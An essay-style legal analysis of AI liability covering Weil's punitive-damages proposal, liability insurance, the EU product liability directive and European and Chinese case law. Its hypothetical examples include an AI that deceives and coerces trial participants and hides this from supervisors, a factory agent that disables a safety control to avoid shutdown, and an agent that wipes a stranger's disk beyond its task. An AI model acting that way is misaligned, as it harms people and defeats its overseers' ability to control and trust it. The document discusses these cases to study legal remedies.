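Whether suits like California's survive will depend on the wording of any future override. The House's ban would have spared general laws that treat AI in the same way as comparable systems, and both of Bonta's claims arguably rest on such laws. Even a clause expressly preserving common-law claims may not protect them. The federal car safety law of 1966 contained one, but in *Geier v American Honda* (2000) the US Supreme Court still blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers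 a choice of safety devices. A federal AI statute that let developers choose their own safeguards could block claims against them in the same way.

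## A proposal to award punitive damages for near-disasters

Damages for the Hugging Face break-in would not reflect the far greater harm that similar agents might do. Waiting to sue until that harm occurs would not work well either, because a developer can pay only what it owns and what its insurers cover, and after an extreme catastrophe there might be no functioning court to order payment.

Some claims already exceed any defendant's wealth. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, faced potential tort liabilities of at least $40 trillion, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. That is more than the United States produces in a year. Under one bankruptcy plan, a person with an addiction linked to a Purdue prescription might have received as little as $3,500.

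### What a developer with limited wealth will spend on safety

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows the totals under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected payout | Developer's total | Society's total |
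|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 205 | 400 |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but the developer saves money by stopping at the basic one, because it can never lose more than $5 billion.

Ramakrishnan argues that fault liability gives better incentives here, since a developer that takes reasonable care may owe nothing, but these numbers only partly support that. The developer would adopt the advanced regime if courts required it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Avoiding a 2 per cent chance of losing everything is worth only $100 million to this company, half the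 cost of the comprehensive regime.

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little evidence that they are judgment-proof for losses of a size that commercial insurers might cover, which is at most about $20 billion. But some of the disasters that researchers discuss would cost trillions.

### Strict liability for some AI development

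The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). As a first step, courts could extend by analogy the strict liability that American law imposes for "abnormally dangerous" activities. This category owes much to *Rylands v Fletcher*, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under the third Restatement of Torts, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil would add the training and release of AI systems whose abilities are hard to predict and whose goals are hard to control.

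Weil thinks courts judge negligence too narrowly. When a car hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, it might ask whether an AI developer skipped a standard test, but not whether the developer should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disputes this, citing a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's supreme court said a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

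Ramakrishnan also doubts that AI fits the category. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to those who use them. As more companies build powerful models, it also becomes harder to call the activity uncommon. The point about sellers is weaker when a developer runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how to account for AI's benefits. A developer that is strictly liable for every misuse of its model may block requests for computer code that is useful to most people but that a few could use to cause harm. Weil would reward useful AI with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not reduce the developer's incentive to block that code.

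### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Under strict liability alone, the developer in the table would still face the basic regime. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, but the way it happened suggests the system could have caused a harm that nobody could pay for.

The main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that releasing such a system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

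When injuries differ, the catastrophe risk has to be divided between them. Weil gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages, *S*, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the claimant's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that the developer could pay for. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If measures that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophe risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ across all the harms that the developer could pay for.

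Suppose the developer in the table above runs AI agents in two factories. In one, an agent disables a safety control to avoid being switched off, and a fire does $10 million of damage. In the other, an agent misreads a thermometer and ruins machinery worth $10 million. Precautions that halve the risk of the first kind of accident would cut the catastrophe risk by 40 per cent, so *E*ₚ is 0.8. The figure for the second kind is 10 per cent, so *E*ₚ is 0.2. The average *E*ₚ is 0.5, and each owner suffered half the total harm. The next table shows the punitive damages.

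| Estimated chance of a $200 billion catastrophe | *N* | Disabled safety control | Misread thermometer | Each owner, if *E*ₚ were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (basic regime) | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | $400 million | $1 billion |
| 0.5% (advanced regime) | $1 billion | $800 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| 0.1% (comprehensive regime) | $200 million | $160 million | $40 million | $100 million |

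The developer could never pay $200 billion, but it can pay $2 billion. If it expects accidents like these to happen and lead to such awards, the comprehensive regime becomes its cheapest choice. The owner of the burnt factory would receive up to 160 times the damage, and Weil suggests sending part of such awards to a fund for AI safety.

### There may be no near misses

Weil concedes that the calculation fails if an AI system causes no serious trouble until it causes a catastrophe. But in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he suggests that there will often be a warning, because some badly behaved systems will have narrow goals or will try something ambitious and fail. Few such cases need to reach court, as long as developers expect to pay damages if one does.

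A further difficulty is that near misses may be rare. Suppose the drug-trial system had only a one-in-ten chance of causing any compensable harm before a catastrophe. A $2 billion award would then cost the developer only $200 million on average, and restoring the full incentive would take an award of $20 billion. Weil's formula allows for this in principle, because *C*ₜ is the harm the developer could expect, not the harm that occurred. But Weil also suggests that juries could use the harm that occurred, which would make the award too small. And a $20 billion award may again be more than the developer can pay.

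### Developers may prevent only the small accidents

A developer could avoid punitive damages by eliminating small failures and leaving the large risk in place. The formula partly prevents this. Better thermometers, for example, would save the developer the cost of ruined machinery, but if any accident that required compensation still happened, the developer would owe the rest of the punitive damages in that case. If it prevented every small accident, there would be no claimant and it would pay nothing, even if the large risk remained.

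Chen and Hua's economic model in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* supports the worry. It covers products, such as self-driving cars, that cause ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society. These higher damages can produce the ideal outcome when safety research reduces an AI system's general risk, but not when the research specifically targets the extreme risk.

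Large awards could also make developers more reluctant to study their own models. Ramakrishnan points out that a record of known dangers already exposes a company to punitive damages. Weil would base *N* on what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had or should have had, so ignorance would not always protect the developer. But if the company never ran the relevant tests, a claimant would have to show what they would have revealed.

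### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Weil proposes using tests to estimate the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe, since nobody can look it up. For each route to disaster, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another the chance that a capable model would take it. If these were 10 per cent and 1 per cent, that route would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The total would be a minimum, because testers will not think of every route.

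Weil replies to sceptics that regulators also need to know the size of a risk to decide which precautions are worth requiring, and they must decide earlier, with less information. A jury would know how the system had failed, but it would have to estimate the risk at the time of release, because the failure may have led the developer to withdraw the model. Weil adds that individual juries can be wrong as long as juries' estimates are right on average.

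That last argument assumes that developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $1 billion and juries are equally likely to award $100 million or $1.9 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay only $1 billion will pay $550 million on average. The comparison with regulators is also incomplete, because an official can require a cheap and obviously useful precaution without knowing whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

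### Limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which the second Restatement describes as "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Weil wants to drop this requirement because even a careful developer can create a risk of harm it could never pay for. Ramakrishnan thinks the existing rule would cover some of the worst cases, because a developer that released a model knowing it could not control a serious danger could face punitive damages.

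The US Supreme Court has also used the Constitution's guarantee of due process to limit the size of punitive damages. In *BMW v Gore* (1996), Alabama's supreme court had allowed $2 million in punitive damages to a buyer who lost $4,000 because his new car had been repainted without his knowledge. The US Supreme Court found this grossly excessive and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and what fines the law imposed for similar conduct. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in ordinary damages, and said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional.

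In *Benavides*, the punitive damages were about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the losses. Of the awards to the two factory owners in the table, only the smallest, $40 million for a loss of $10 million, has a ratio below ten. Weil's drug-trial award has a ratio of 200.

The word "potential" partly supports Weil's proposal. In *TXO v Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, although it may consider the danger to them in judging how bad the conduct was. This rule limits Weil's proposal because nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

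Weil thinks courts are unlikely to make these changes. Courts have not adopted Shavell's older proposal to raise awards when many victims never sue. Weil would prefer a statute, which could also give developers advance notice, and says that arguing for liability does not mean arguing that judges should create it. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not override the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

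Civil-law courts are generally more hostile to punitive damages. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensatory part of a Californian judgment but not the $400,000 in punitive damages, because German private law exists to compensate and leaves punishment to the criminal courts. The French Cour de cassation held in 2010 that punitive damages are not unacceptable in themselves, but refused to enforce a Californian award it found disproportionate to the loss. A European developer with no assets in America might therefore never pay an award of the kind Weil proposes.

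Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, adopts strict liability but does not cover near misses. Developers of the most powerful models would be liable only once a model had killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, done $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Courts would not have to estimate the risk of harms that never happened. But the bill does not solve the problem in the first table, because a developer facing a $200 billion claim would still pay only what it had.

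### How nuclear power solved the problem

In the 1950s American companies were unwilling to build nuclear power stations if a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy as much insurance as the market offered, then $60 million, and promised up to $500 million more from the government. It capped liability at the total, $560 million. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) reports that this limit lasted until 1982.

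Congress later replaced most of the government's contribution with a charge on the industry. If the damages from an accident exceed the operator's insurance, every operator has to contribute. By 2024 the insurance and the industry's contributions together came to about $16 billion. Operators must also waive most of their defences after a serious accident, which makes their liability strict in practice. In 1988 Congress barred punitive damages in cases where the government might have to pay, whereas Weil wants courts to award them in AI cases.

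European countries also divide the cost into layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a minimum of €700 million from private insurance under the Paris Convention, €500 million from the state where the accident happens and €300 million from the member states together. The total, €1.5 billion, is about a tenth of the American figure.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and insurance would be compulsory. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's bill, this scheme would also cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Trout expects insurers to make developers more careful, as they did in nuclear power. American reactor operators buy liability insurance from a single pool, which sends engineers to inspect the plants. After its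 warnings went unheeded, a separate industry body once took them to a power company's board, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

Weil rejects this model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A cap would also leave the public to bear the worst losses. Trout argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would reduce how much AI developers build without making them more careful. Weil thinks building less would be the right response if the expected harm exceeded the benefits.

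### What insurers cover now

Weil also wants a law requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that underestimates the risk would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. As with steam boilers, insurance would make developers more careful only if insurers inspected them properly or charged more for bad practices.

The present market offers little cover for the harms that matter most here. At the end of 2025 Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, described which ordinary policies might apply:

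| Policy | When it might pay | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | A carelessly built agent gives false information or makes a bad financial transaction | Rarely mentions AI-specific risks |
| Commercial general liability | An AI system built into a physical product injures someone or damages property | Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions |
| Cyber | An agent creates a security weakness or makes a data breach worse | Unusual for a claim against a developer |

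Brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. But nearly all policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout for a single event. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Cover for smaller losses has since become less certain. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. In September, most policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability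 and errors-and-omissions policies, and most customers had not checked theirs. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that businesses will hesitate to use AI without cover.

Anthropic acknowledged the gap when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, warning investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers are able to cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

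Compulsory insurance would also conflict with Weil's punitive damages in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because state law forbids insurers to pay punitive damages. A legislature that wanted both would have to change that rule and decide what happens if no insurer offers enough cover. In that case, Weil would let a developer release the model only if its investors supplied the money instead, so the insurance requirement could amount to a ban on the most dangerous models.

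## AI liability in the European Union, Germany, France and China

The key question in *Garcia* was whether a chatbot app is a product, and European legislators have settled that question for their own courts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software and AI systems, and the EU's 27 member states must change their national law to comply. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under its original wording, neither the old law nor the new one covered products launched on that day, a mistake the EU corrected in May 2026.

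### The directive of 1985 and France's ten-year delay

The old law, a 1985 directive, still governs products launched before the changeover. Victims must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time, unless a state has abolished this defence.

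States had until July 1988 to adopt these rules. France took until May 1998, although the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against it in 1993. French law already protected victims well, and the defence for undiscoverable defects became very contentious after blood products infected thousands of patients with HIV. In April 1998, three weeks before the French statute, the Cour de cassation had already interpreted the existing code in the light of the directive and held a blood transfusion centre liable to an infected patient's family.

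The Court of Justice ruled against France again in 2002 because the new statute was too generous. Among other things, the statute compensated small property losses that the directive excluded and held shops liable as if they had made the goods. France corrected only part of this, and in 2006 the Court imposed a penalty of €31,650 a day until France complied fully. The 2002 ruling established that states may not give victims more than the directive does on the matters it covers. The new directive contains the same restriction, which also limits what national judges can do about AI.

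### When software is a product

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, so a developer cannot avoid liability by calling its chatbot a service. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

EU product liability law does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper whose health column recommended applying a poultice of grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her skin. The Court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this distinction between information and products, which is close to the one Judge Conway drew in *Garcia*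 between an app and the ideas expressed in it. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, its answer is information, but it comes from software that the developer designed and could have tested. Treating the answer as the output of a product seems better, because no editor at the company chose the words, but no court has yet applied the directive to such a case.

Several other provisions suit AI. Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. According to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles), a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm, and states may no longer cap the total a manufacturer has to pay.

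A model that a developer launched in 2025 and keeps updating can also come under the new rules, because the law treats it as a new product once an update or the system's own continuous learning substantially modifies it. In general, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

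The victim can claim from the developer, from a company that sells the system under its own brand, or from both, and each owes the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is also liable. The manufacturer cannot deduct a share for a third party's mistake. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its 33 per cent share of the victims' losses. Under the directive, the victims could have claimed all of their compensatory damages from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover part from the driver.

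### Help with proof

The claimant still has to prove damage, defect and causation. Someone injured by an AI system rarely knows how it works, so the directive provides two forms of help.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the defendant to compile new documents from its data in a form that a layperson can understand, but it must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. This is a larger change in Europe than it would be in America. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, notes that courts in some of them have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

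The other is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
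| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. A recital gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that makes proof difficult. Claimants need not explain how the system works to show that they face this difficulty. The German fowl pest ruling shifted only the burden of proving fault, whereas the directive also helps claimants who cannot fully prove a defect.

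The presumption does not help claimants much if showing that something is "likely" takes nearly as much evidence as ordinary proof. The drafters wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, and left courts to decide how much evidence is enough. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption easier for claimants to use. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the two countries can adopt that wording.

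### Defects that nobody could discover

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by failing to read the research. The relevant period also includes the time when the manufacturer controls the product, for example because it can still send updates. A developer that hosts its own model therefore has to keep up with research for as long as the model is in service.

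This defence conflicts with the recital on unexpected behaviour. Developers know that their models sometimes do things nobody predicted, but often cannot say what a model will do next. Whether the defence applies may depend on whether "the defect" means the particular mistake, which may have been undiscoverable, or a tendency to make dangerous mistakes, which developers have known about for years.

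Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar choice in 1995, after a bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found the hairline crack. The court rejected this defence because the industry knew that reused bottles could have such cracks, even if it could not find every one. By the same reasoning, a developer who releases a model with a known tendency to err should pay for the individual errors. This reasoning may not carry over to AI, because the court treated the crack as a manufacturing fault and reserved the defence for dangers in a product's design. A model's tendency to err may count as a design danger, since every copy of the model has the same design.

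States can also abolish the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A developer whose product has the same undiscoverable defect in both countries could therefore owe damages in Finland but not in Germany.

### The harms left out and the withdrawn AI directive

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It excludes property used exclusively for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses them privately. It also doesn't cover invasion of privacy, discrimination, or financial loss without injury or damage. Many of the mistakes that businesses expect AI agents to make would cause only financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the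 customer's money. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves its customers to bear their losses from its agent.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to claim for some of the excluded harms. The European Commission proposed both directives on 28 September 2022 (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA*). The second would have applied to claims based on fault, including those against companies that merely use AI. For example, if a bank's high-risk AI system rejected loan applicants because of their ethnic origin, a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about the system. If the applicants proved that the bank had breached a relevant duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the system's decision, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the decision.

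In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025. The EU therefore has no general liability law for AI. Victims of harms that the product directive doesn't cover depend on other legislation, such as data protection and discrimination rules, and on national codes written long before computers.

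### Which countries are ready

According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted the new product liability rules by August 2026. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the bill had passed. From 9 December, German consumers can claim for lost data as well as for injuries from apps and AI systems. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains the change for users of Apple devices.

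Austria will miss the 9 December deadline for adopting the EU's new product liability rules. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Januschewsky, who was about to release an app, thought the new rules were more important for small software firms than the EU's AI Act.

France was still at an early stage of transposing the directive in August. In *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, the member of parliament Sacha Houlié asked in December 2025 whether the government would include the directive in the general reform of civil liability begun in 2017, and noted that this reform had never been carried out. The Justice Ministry circulated a draft a month later. In *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*, a report for the Paris Bar, Kowalski (2026)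 found that the draft did not expressly mention psychological harm, lost data or the liability of companies that supply software components.

If a state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, its courts cannot apply the directive directly in a lawsuit between two private parties, because directives bind only states. But the courts must interpret national law to fit the directive as far as the wording allows, much as the Cour de cassation did in 1998. The French code's existing rules cover "movable" goods, and a judge could read that word to include software. If the national wording does not allow such a reading, the victim may be able to sue the state for its delay.

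### Can software have a custodian?

Where the directive does not apply, French claimants may try the custodian rule in article 1242 of the Civil Code. Courts have applied it to gas and electricity as well as solid objects, but these are all physical. The article mentions only "things", and judges who developed a rule from it to cover tugs and lorries could extend that rule to software. The abandoned 2017 reform bill would have prevented this by restricting the rule to physical things.

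A claimant could also base the claim on a machine that runs the software. A delivery robot is clearly a thing. So is the computer from which an agent sends a harmful command, although a court might consider the computer's role in the damage too remote.

It is harder to decide who has the "use, direction and control" that *Franck* requires of a custodian, because neither the user nor the developer of an AI agent has all three powers. The user chooses the agent's task and benefits from the result. The developer decides how the underlying model behaves, can change it overnight and can suspend the user's account.

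French courts can divide custody in such cases. The legal scholar Berthold Goldman proposed in the 1940s that the person using a thing should be liable for its behaviour, while the person responsible for its internal make-up should be liable for its structure. Courts adopted the idea in cases about exploding gas containers and later applied it to bottles and television sets. They reserve it mainly for things that can do harm by their own internal force, a category that could reasonably include AI agents.

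Suppose a user tells an agent to flood a clinic's booking system with requests. The harm comes from how the agent was used, so the user is liable as its custodian. If the user asks for one appointment and the agent floods the system without being told to, the fault is in the agent's structure, which suggests that the developer is liable. Most real cases will be less clear. An expert could look for a faulty valve in a gas container, but an agent's behaviour depends on both its training and its instructions, and small changes in wording can produce very different results.

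EU law is a further obstacle. The Court of Justice held in 2002 that victims can still use national rules with a different basis from the product liability directive, such as fault, but not national strict product liability rules with the same basis. A claim that the developer had custody of a defective structure closely resembles a product liability claim, so a French judge might have to apply the directive instead, including its exclusions. Article 1242 would then be most useful against users and deployers, although the developer is better placed to prevent the harm.

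### What courts have decided so far

LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?* describes judges gradually dividing responsibility for AI errors between designers and users. The clearest European rulings concern false or damaging words, and disagreement over such cases predates chatbots. In 2013 the highest civil courts of Germany and France ruled in opposite ways on Google's autocomplete feature, which suggests search terms as people type. In Germany, the suggestions linked a businessman with "fraud" and "Scientology". The Federal Court of Justice treated them as Google's own content and held that Google had to act once it knew that they violated someone's rights. Five weeks later, the Cour de cassation rejected an insurance company's complaint that Google had suggested the word "crook" after the insurer's name. It reasoned that an automatic process with unpredictable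 results does not express any intention by Google. The company had sued for insult, which requires an intention to express the words, so the ruling does not rule out a negligence claim.

German courts have continued in the direction they took in 2013. A business information service's software attached an official notice to the wrong company, and the service reported that the company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel ordered the service not to repeat the statement. The service argued that no human had been involved, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to publish the software's results.

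In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg applied similar reasoning to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had written on the social network X that the campaign group Campact, which is funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI because the company had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through Grok's account. In the same month the regional court in Frankfurt rejected an application by a doctors' association over Google's AI-generated summary about a surgical procedure. The court found that the summary, read as a whole, was not false, but accepted that a false one could in principle break competition law.

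These decisions came quickly because the claimants wanted injunctions. German law allows an injunction against a continuing or threatened violation without proof of fault, but damages generally require fault. The rulings therefore do not settle what a developer would have to pay for harm already done, or what precautions would count as reasonable.

A copyright case dealt more directly with whether the developer or the user is responsible. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI responsible when ChatGPT reproduced protected song lyrics in reply to simple requests. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for what they asked it to produce. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, and the users' simple requests did not determine the content. A French judge deciding who controlled an AI agent could use the same reasoning.

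Chinese judges also apply a civil code, in force since 2021. Under article 1165, liability generally depends on fault unless a law provides otherwise. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

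The court dismissed the claim in a decision that became public in January 2026. It held that a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise. It also held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company, because the company had not authorised the offer. The judges also refused to apply strict product liability. They classified the chatbot as a service, observed that its answers are not usually highly dangerous, and worried that strict liability would burden a developing industry.

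Applying fault liability, the court held that the company had a strict duty to keep out content that Chinese law prohibits, but for ordinary mistakes only had to warn users clearly and use the industry's normal methods of improving accuracy. The company had displayed warnings and connected the model to a search tool that retrieved source material, so the court found that it had taken reasonable care. Liang also had not shown any actual loss. Neither side appealed.

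The Guangzhou Internet Court enforced the duty in February 2024, when it ordered a website to pay 10,000 yuan after its image generator reproduced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The website had no complaints procedure, did not warn users about infringing others' rights and did not label its images as AI-generated. But a developer can satisfy much of this standard with notices, which cost far less than a more accurate model. Basing the standard on the industry's normal methods also gives developers little reason to improve them. By contrast, the court in *The T.J. Hooper*, the American case about tugs without radios, held that following industry custom does not by itself prove reasonable care.

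Liang would probably have lost under the European directive too, having suffered no injury and no damage to property or data. The two approaches would differ if a chatbot's answer led someone to take a dangerous drug. The Hangzhou court's reasoning suggests a negligence claim, against which the company could cite its warnings. A European court that treated the problem as defective software would have to disregard the warnings if the software was still unsafe.

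### An agent that deletes a stranger's data

Suppose Anna rents a desk in a shared office and asks an AI agent to free up space on her computer. The agent finds its way through the office network and wipes a disk belonging to Bruno, whom she has never met. The disk held family photographs, which cost €2,000 to recover, and drawings for his clients, which cost €10,000 to redo. Bruno is self-employed and has no backup. The agent's developer released it after 9 December 2026, in a country that has adopted the new rules.

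Under the directive, Bruno can claim €2,000 from the developer. Tidying a disk is a foreseeable use, and wiping someone else's disk is arguably an obvious malfunction, so the court may presume a defect. Careless instructions from Anna would not reduce his claim. He gets nothing for the drawings, because he used those files for work. Anna did not make the agent, so she owes him nothing under these rules.

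Germany's general tort law protects property, and German courts have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that stores them, so Bruno can also claim for the drawings. Under the fowl pest case, he has to prove that the agent was defective and caused the loss. The developer then has to prove that it was not at fault. Bruno could also sue Anna if she carelessly gave the agent too much access. But if he had kept his files with a cloud company, the disk would not be his, and it is unsettled whether German tort law protects the data themselves. A criminal provision on deleting data could support a claim, but only if somebody acted intentionally.

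In France, article 1240 covers any kind of loss, so it makes no difference where Bruno kept his files or what he used them for. He must prove that Anna or the developer was at fault. Under article 1242, he would not have to prove fault if a court accepted that software is a thing and could decide who its custodian was.

| Rule | Photographs | Drawings | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | €2,000 | €0 | Proving a defect, unless the court presumes it |
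| German general law, Bruno's own disk | €2,000 | €10,000 | Proving a defect, or Anna's carelessness |
| German general law, cloud storage | Uncertain | Uncertain | Data may not be protected |
| French article 1240 | €2,000 | €10,000 | Proving fault |
| French article 1242 | €2,000 | €10,000 | Whether software is a thing, and who is its custodian |

Bruno may care more about photographs that no expert can recover. The directive leaves compensation for such non-material loss to national law. French courts can award money for the distress, but German law generally does not allow this when the damage is to property.

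## Civil-law and common-law courts compared on speed and coherence

The table compares the historical cases to test the common claim that judge-made law adapts to new machines faster than a code does. The starting date is the first recorded harm or, if that is unknown, the year the machine came into use. A "ruling for victims" is one that removed the main obstacle to their claims, and a rule counts as settled once courts generally followed it. Figures in brackets are years since the starting date, and a dash means there was no such step or no clear record of one.

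| Harm | Start | First ruling for victims | Settled rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Common law* | | | | |
| Railway sparks, England | 1832 | 1846 (14) | 1893 (61), for railways | 1905 (73) |
| Railway workers, United States | 1837 | None | 1842 (5), for employers | 1908 (71) |
| Burst reservoirs, England | 1852 | 1866 (14) | 1868 (16) | Clauses in private Acts |
| Motor vehicles, England | 1896 | None | 1909 (13), for owners | None |
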